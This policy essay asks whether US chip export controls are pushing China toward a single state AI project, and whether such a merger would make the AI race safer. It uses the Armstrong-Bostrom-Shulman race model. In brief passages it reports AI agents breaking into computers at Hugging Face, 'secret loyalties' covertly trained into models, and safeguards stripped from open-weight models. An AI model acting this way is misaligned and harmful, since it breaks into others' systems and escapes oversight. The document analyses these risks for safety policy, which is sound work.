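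In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that the controls helped shape the Five-Year Plan for 2026–30 by pushing China to get more work out of the chips it has. The plan includes the national network and tighter control over local data-center projects. It also encourages companies and agencies to move from their own server rooms to public clouds such as Alibaba's and Huawei's, which use machines more efficiently. Schaefer cites CAICT data that put China's cloud utilization rate at about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States.

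She thinks the state can do little more to speed up chipmaking, which has become an engineering problem, but can do a lot to reduce waste. That plausibly explains why efficiency became a higher priority. But she also expects a more efficient system to serve China well whatever happens with the controls, so Beijing would have had a reason to pursue one anyway. Sending more customers to Alibaba and Huawei would also strengthen two competing companies.

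Paul Triolo, writing in the same forum, finds the new plan much more concerned with security and bottlenecks than the 2021 plan. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan and six in the old one. Triolo points out that officials drafted the old plan before the main chip controls and before generative AI took off. Comparing the two plans therefore can't show which of those changes mattered more. The new plan's opening chapter, reproduced in HK01's *新華社發布《十五五規劃綱要》全18篇62章 全文睇清*, warns of protectionism, hegemonism and power politics but doesn't mention the United States or chips.

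Other parts of official policy point away from a single project. Ben Murphy of CSET notes that the plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical routes and partners in state-funded projects. The October 2026 guidelines on new productive forces support private companies in leading major national research tasks, according to Global Times' *China rolls out 19 measures for new quality productive forces*. They also let officials turn a company's research project into a national one if it meets strategic needs. Beijing could use that procedure to build a national project around DeepSeek or to give ten companies a project each. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the leadership promises to punish officials whose blind investment causes major losses, so avoiding waste is still a reason to centralize apart from scarcity.

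Scientists have stated the scarcity motive more openly than ministries have. In Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, the network scientist Liu Yunjie writes of a foreign blockade and says national security and defense depend on compute. But he also cites computing and network programs in the European Union, Japan and the United States, none of which faces a blockade.

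Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist and delegate to China's national advisory body, went further in 2024. MERICS quotes him complaining that the "battle of a hundred models" had spread compute too thin and delayed "sovereign-level foundation models". He wanted the state to form teams as it had for "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the nuclear and space program of the 1960s. This is very close to the argument for a centralized national project, but more than two years later Beijing had not taken his advice.

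### The chips Beijing turned down

According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews, Beijing was limiting purchases of Nvidia chips before the H200 went on sale in China. Government-supported data centers had to use domestic chips. In 2025 officials also stopped the largest technology companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for China, and claimed that Chinese chips were now as good. The article also reported that state-owned enterprises and sensitive agencies would not be allowed to use H200s.

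The H200 is a better test because Chinese companies wanted it. By December 2025 they had ordered more than 2 million, according to *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia’s H200*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The table shows what each government did next. It draws on that report and on Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026), and CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

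| 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| January | Begins case-by-case licensing | Customs bars the chips, then officials approve several hundred thousand, mainly for three internet companies |
| May | Has cleared ten companies to buy | Companies hold back after official guidance, and Nvidia has delivered nothing |
| July | Has licensed more buyers | Officials reportedly offer small quantities for training, perhaps under 200,000 in total |
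| August | Licenses remain in force | The first deliveries arrive under individual import permits |
| November | Restricts rented compute abroad; Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China | Officials still withhold approval for large imports |

American officials were in more of a hurry than Chinese ones to clear H200 sales to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the US export-control bureau pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, CNA reports. Mainland resellers were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

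An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 and more memory, so the stockpile equals about 30 percent of China's total at the end of 2025. It exceeds both the highest estimate of Huawei's output that year and the 360,000 H100-equivalents available for a frontier training run under the middle estimate.

But the 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and doesn't fit well with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. At last year's server prices, that would buy around 64,000 chips. Most of the stockpile may not yet have counted as sold, or it may be smaller than the sources believe. Nvidia has not explained why it stopped shipping.

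Even the full 600,000 would have closed little of the gap with the United States. Added to the 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025, they would have raised its share of world compute from about 10 percent to less than 13 percent. American controls on better chips, the limits of Chinese factories and lower Chinese spending account for the rest of the gap.

Reuters attributes Beijing's reluctance to a fear of depending on American technology. Engadget also mentions a worry that someone could tamper with the chips while they are in the United States, which they pass through so that Washington can collect its 25 percent cut. The export controls contribute to both fears. Washington banned sales of the weaker H20 in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July, and a buyer who has seen that happen may prefer a worse chip from a supplier it controls. The export controls can therefore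 make chips scarce in China even when Washington is willing to sell them.

Beijing's choice to keep the chips out is still hard to square with an urgent wish to match the American frontier. It could have used them to create a single leading developer without taking anything from the others. If the largest developer had 400,000 of China's 2 million H100-equivalents, giving it the whole stockpile would have raised its share from 20 to 38 percent. Instead, several internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each. This rationing spread chips across companies, and it happened because Beijing was turning away chips that Chinese companies could have bought.

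James also reports that each company could buy up to 100,000 H200s but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, beyond Beijing's reach, which complicates the pooling argument.

Officials may handle the next product the same way. In September the industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many RTX Pro 5500s they planned to buy, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). The RTX Pro 5500 is a weaker Nvidia workstation chip that complies with the American rules. The ministry could use the answers to set quotas, but it may only want to know how much business Huawei might lose.

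### Earlier technology drives

The precedent that Zhang has in mind is the nuclear program, which the state ran from the start and controlled more tightly after losing Soviet help. The leadership decided to build a bomb in 1955 and set up a state missile academy in 1956, while Soviet help was still on its way. Moscow withdrew its offer of a prototype bomb in 1959 and recalled its experts in 1960. In 1962, the Party put the work under a committee led by Premier Zhou Enlai, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

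Like the hubs, China's drive for better chips began well before the controls, but China organized it quite differently. A national fund created in 2014 raised about 139 billion yuan for its first phase, and local governments added their own money and pursued their own goals. A 128 billion yuan factory project in Wuhan collapsed before it made any chips for sale, and Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed conglomerate, defaulted on its bonds in 2020. The drive was scattered and wasteful, and the American restrictions of 2019 and 2020 gave Beijing a reason to tighten its control.

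Beijing seems to exert the most control over work on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process that prints the smallest features on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, and it cannot sell them to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers, while Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes. The prototype had not yet produced working chips. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. In this case, a foreign ban on one machine does appear to have led to a centralized project.

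Beijing also spent heavily on electric cars, about $231 billion from 2009 to 2023 by a CSIS estimate, but hundreds of companies competed for buyers. Many failed, and a few, such as BYD, became world leaders.

| Program | Known target? | Who buys the result? | Main bottleneck | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and missiles | Yes | Only the state | Nuclear material and expertise | One state command |
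| Chips since 2014 | Yes, but it keeps moving | Electronics companies | Many machines, materials and skills | State money spread over many firms and cities |
| EUV lithography | Yes, ASML's machine | A few chip factories | One machine | Reported central coordination |
| Electric cars | Only roughly | Millions of drivers | None under foreign control | Subsidized competition |
| Frontier AI models | Partly | Companies and the public | Advanced chips | Competition with state steering |

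The projects Beijing controlled centrally had a known target and few or no private customers. In these respects, AI is closer to electric cars than to the bomb. It has many customers, and its target is only partly known. Chinese developers can see what American models do, but those models keep improving, and nobody knows which methods will work best next.

AI resembles the centralized cases in its shortage of chips. But the bottleneck is in making chips, and Beijing has intervened most there, in EUV and reportedly in the distribution of factory capacity. Scarcity can lead a government to centralize the supply of an input while letting the companies that need it compete. This is a reasonable approach for a government that wants both more chips and many uses for them.

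Four cases chosen because they are famous can't establish a rule, but they suggest what might change Beijing's mind. If the most valuable use of a model were secret, such as breaking into foreign networks, the state would become the main customer and AI would look much more like the nuclear program. That could happen with or without a chip shortage.

### The American comparison

The United States has most of the world's AI compute, yet its government has also drawn closer to its AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A month later the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. In November 2024 a congressional commission had made one of the plainest official calls for a national project, recommending a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

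China's chip shortage can't explain any of this directly. Officials in both countries think AI will matter for military power and economic strength, and Chorzempa finds striking similarities between their AI plans, which both treat the technology as crucial to strategic competition. If that belief brings American companies closer to the state, it would probably do the same to Chinese companies under any chip policy. The travel limits on Chinese researchers and the approvals for foreign investment fit this explanation better than scarcity, since neither gives China more chips.

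The comparison with the United States has limits. American developers also complain of a chip shortage, though a milder one, and some American measures are a response to China. Washington has not merged its developers or given one of them most of the chips. So fear of a rival's capabilities can explain why a government steers its AI companies, but the American case is not an example of that fear leading to concentration. Beijing was also more interventionist to begin with. Chorzempa sees the role of the state as the biggest difference between the two plans, with the American one focused on removing barriers and the Chinese one on securing "self-reliant, controllable" supplies.

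### What would change if the controls did?

Looser export controls would probably change less than their supporters or critics expect. When Washington loosened controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing replaced much of the American restriction with its own. Chinese officials might make more exceptions for Nvidia's best chips, which Chinese factories are further from matching. But they would still want Huawei to have customers and factory capacity, because Washington could change its policy again.

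Tighter controls are already being tried. Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that, since the November rule on rented compute, some sellers of Nvidia chips have told cloud companies to drop all Chinese customers if they want more chips. That demand goes further than the rule. A bill that has passed the House of Representatives would give Washington broader power over cloud services.

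So far, the companies are looking for substitutes separately rather than pooling resources, though a few weeks is too short a time to judge. ByteDance and others found in early tests that large groups of RTX Pro 5500s can do the initial training of small models, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips*. Chinese companies have ordered more than 10 million of these chips, although Nvidia plans to make only 6 million over the next one to two years and Beijing may not allow bulk purchases. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly working with Huawei.

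The table gives the most likely effects on each kind of centralization.

| | If controls loosen | If controls tighten | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scheduling | Continues, mainly to reduce waste | Continues, with more work on mixing chips | High |
| Rationing of imported chips | Continues while Beijing protects Chinese chipmakers | Matters more for each company, if any chips still arrive | Moderate |
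| Rationing of factory capacity | Eases slowly | Becomes stricter | Moderate |
| Concentration in one developer | Less likely than now | More likely than now, but still improbable | Low |
| Takeover | Depends mostly on capabilities or a crisis | Somewhat more likely if developers lose compute abroad | Low |

Confidence falls toward the bottom of the table because concentration and takeover have not happened, so their timing can't be compared with that of the controls. Tighter controls would also have opposing effects, bringing more training back within Beijing's reach but pushing each company to find its own substitutes.

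The H200s in Hong Kong offer an unusually good test of whether scarcity drives centralization. If Chinese companies lose their machines in Malaysia in early 2027 and Beijing still keeps the stockpile out of the mainland, it cares more about self-reliance than about frontier AI. If it lets the chips in and divides them among ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and the start-ups, scarcity will have changed its import policy but not the structure of the industry. If it sends most of them to one developer, that would be the strongest evidence yet that scarcity leads to a single project.

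## Would a single Chinese project make the race safer or more dangerous?

If China concentrated its compute in one developer, fewer teams would be racing to build the most powerful AI, which should make the race safer. But the remaining teams might be more hostile to one another and more evenly matched, and either change would make the race more dangerous. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say which is largest.

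### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. A team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model uses these variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*. A large *µ* means that skill and resources matter much more than cutting corners.
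- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at *e* = 1 it would find losing as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the overall risk depends only on the winner's safety level. The teams choose safety levels that form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing only its own level.

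The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

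*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*)

If *µ* is at least *en*, teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.

The result changes when teams know more about capability. If all teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. A leader with a big lead can therefore be careful and still win, but a close and hostile rival forces it to cut corners on safety. If teams know only their own capability, the weaker teams cut corners most.

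Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities. More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do too. But when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high, extra teams make the race safer because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win.

### Fewer teams, more enmity

Suppose three American and three Chinese developers are racing, and the Chinese ones merge. The table shows the risk of disaster, assuming *µ* = 1.2 and using invented levels of enmity.

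| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six teams, *e* = 0.4 | 50% | 66% | 60% |
| Four teams, *e* = 0.4 | 25% | 56% | 48% |
| Four teams, *e* = 0.6 | 50% | 66% | 61% |
| Four teams, *e* = 0.8 | 63% | 72% | 70% |

If enmity stays the same, the merger lowers the risk in every column. If enmity rises by half, the risk returns to about its original level, and a larger rise makes the race more dangerous than it was before the merger. The percentages are not forecasts, and nobody knows how much a merger would raise enmity, so we can't tell from the model whether a merger would make the race safer overall.

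The table also assumes that the merged project is no stronger than one of the three developers it replaced, although the purpose of pooling chips is to catch up. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, enmity is 0.8, and the American leader is ahead by 0.4. The leader's safety is then 0.5. If pooling halves the lead, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent, even if enmity doesn't change.

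### The case for merging developers

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that the overall effect of merging Western developers is very unclear, but guesses that a merger would be harmful because it would concentrate power. One of its arguments reverses when applied to China. Pooling Western compute could reduce racing, because a country further ahead has more room to slow down later. China is behind, so pooling its compute would narrow the American lead by perhaps 4 to 10 months and leave American developers less time for caution.

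Other arguments apply better to China. Chinese developers would no longer need to rush out models to beat one another. Forethought thinks this benefit may be modest in the West, because teams inside one project can still compete and because governments can regulate companies without merging them. Both points apply to China, the second probably more strongly, since Beijing already has more control over its companies than Western governments do. The merged project would also still be racing the Americans. And competition can make developers more careful, for example when they look for faults in one another's systems.

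Having fewer developers also means fewer chances for an accident, whether or not they are racing. If each of six developers had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 26 percent. If three Chinese developers merged into one, leaving four developers with the same 5 percent risk each, it would fall to 19 percent. The merged project would have to be nearly three times as accident-prone as each of its predecessors to cancel this reduction. That could happen if it rushed, but a smaller increase would still leave the total risk lower than before the merger.

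Merging China's AI developers into one project would help more with carrying out an agreement than with negotiating one, because American officials already deal with a single government in Beijing that can make rules for all its companies. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents. China could do this more easily with one developer. But officials running a national project might be blamed for its accidents, so they would have a stronger motive to hide them than regulators of a private company would.

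Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit if the project moved its chips to one place. But they couldn't detect undeclared sites by visiting declared ones, and China could probably hide a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents for a year or two. Beijing might also be more reluctant to admit foreigners to its only frontier laboratory than to one of several commercial data centers.

The clearest safety gain from a single project might be fewer open releases. Users can remove the safeguards from models with published weights, such as Kimi K3, and the developers can't take the weights back. A national project would probably keep its weights secret, which would be especially important if a future model could help someone make a biological weapon. But Beijing could ban dangerous releases without merging the labs, and if weights were secret, outside researchers would lose their best way of studying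 Chinese models. Secret weights would also be worth stealing, and Forethought expects one project to be harder to steal from than several but to attract more serious attacks.

### The case against

American officials can now follow much of China's progress through published models and papers. If China stopped publishing them, those officials might well assume the worst and speed up. Secrecy looks helpful in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues because ignorance makes teams more cautious, but the teams in that model have no reason to assume the worst about one another. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

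A national project could also come under military direction. Anthropic was able to refuse to let the Pentagon use its models for some purposes because it was a private company. According to The Cairo Review, China's answer to the risks of military AI is stronger state control, which doesn't allow companies to refuse on moral grounds. But commanders want weapons they can control, and Chinese policy calls for military AI to be "safe, reliable, controllable". The armed forces therefore have their own reason to worry about losing control of a model, though in a crisis they might accept risks that a company selling chatbots would not.

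Outside scrutiny would be harder to replace. Rival developers have the skill to recognize a dangerous system and a commercial reason to expose it. Forethought is especially worried about secret loyalties, in which a model is covertly trained to serve a small group. Beijing could put independent inspectors inside the project, but Forethought points out that governments can drop such checks more easily than companies can escape competition.

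Forethought's concern about political power applies only partly to China. The Communist Party has no organized opposition, and Alibaba and DeepSeek can do little to restrain it, so China has fewer independent centers of power to lose. But China's leaders now depend on many officials, soldiers and engineers to carry out their orders. A small group with sole control of very capable AI would depend on them less, which could make its rule much harder to end. Party leaders have reason to guard against this, because a faction with a secretly loyal model could also use it against them.

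The American response to a Chinese merger may be the most serious problem. Forethought expects a Western merger to make China speed up and perhaps merge its own developers, but acknowledges that China might have too little compute to compete. If China merged first, the United States would not face that shortage. It could respond with stricter testing and better security instead of more speed, but that seems unlikely given its current position. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

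### How each government may misread the other

Each government may take the other's involvement in AI as a sign of militarization. The Cairo Review says this is already happening. Chinese analysts see Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and its engineers' work inside the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will put national security ahead of a company's safety principles. American analysts often take Beijing's influence over Chinese AI companies to mean that those companies are effectively nationalized already. Both readings are partly true, but they overlook the companies' continuing commercial business.

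Even American safety measures can look military to Beijing. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it believed users could bypass the safeguards. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to see this mainly as evidence that American laboratories work closely with intelligence agencies. When the heads of these laboratories compare AI to nuclear weapons, they may be arguing for caution, but Chinese officials may take the comparison as a statement of what Washington intends to build.

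A merger would make such mistakes more likely. At present, American analysts can test the claim that Chinese developers are arms of the state against evidence such as DeepSeek's refusal to give most state investors voting rights. After a merger the claim would be true, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the project was mainly for weapons. If Washington assumed that it was and took closer control of American laboratories, Beijing would probably see its own suspicions as confirmed.

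### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The two governments have started to discuss these risks but have published few commitments. On September 20, 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. His proposal left out chip controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

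EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the U.S.-China AI incident channel was still being planned when Bessent gave a speech on November 10. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent also wanted the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the regional summit there that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that day that officials would settle the incident channel's details within days. It is unclear whether they have done so or held the separate exchange promised for November.

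Bessent said the next day that the presidents had also agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no military limits, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding Bessent described would go further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

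An incident channel could be useful even between hostile governments. Triolo told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models did at the AI platform Hugging Face. A quick explanation might keep the other government from treating such an accident as an attack. The explanation would matter more if China had a single state project, because Washington would find it harder to believe that a break-in by the government's own AI was unintended.

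### What follows for chip controls

Supporters of chip controls can accept a merger in China if the combined project remains well behind. The race model partly supports this view, because a leader can be more careful when its lead is larger. The November rule on rented compute could increase that lead considerably. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress that, by the end of 2027, China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from data centers abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips.

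Critics answer that a weaker rival may be worse for safety if it is also secretive and afraid. The Cairo Review argues that the more Washington justifies its controls by citing AI's catastrophic power, the more reason Beijing has to see American laboratories as part of a national-security project. In the model, this perception raises enmity, *e*. If the controls double the American lead and raise enmity by half, the leader's safety rises by a third, but if they widen the lead by only a quarter with the same rise in enmity, its safety falls by a sixth.

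The formula probably overstates how much the controls improve safety, because the leader in the model always uses its lead to be more careful. Bessent talks about keeping the lead, and Trump has said he won't allow anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. If American developers use their extra time to move further ahead, the controls will improve safety much less.

The model also leaves out the risk from the losing project. A project that trails by a year could still lose control of an AI system, and it would be tempted to skip tests for fear of falling further behind. Supporters can reply that a project with fewer chips would have a less capable system and could run fewer copies of it, so its accidents would probably do less damage.

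Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. A wider gap might therefore make talks easier, but if China gave up hope of catching up, it might refuse limits that would keep it permanently behind.

So far, tighter controls have not ended the talks. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the November rule violated the two presidents' understandings, but Xi called for coordination on AI safety three days after Washington announced the rule. On November 24, Beijing also extended its pause on export restrictions for gallium and other critical minerals. This is only mild evidence against the critics, because Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said Beijing was being patient and could still act, and the deadline for existing data centers to get licenses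 is not until February.

If Washington keeps the controls, it can limit the harm to trust by keeping safety talks separate from them, as Bessent's September proposal did. The Cairo Review suggests a narrow agenda that includes tests for dangerous capabilities, advance notice of high-risk releases and the security of model weights. Washington could discuss all of these without giving China any chips. It would be wise to set up such arrangements before any merger, while Chinese developers still publish enough for outsiders to check some of what Beijing tells them.
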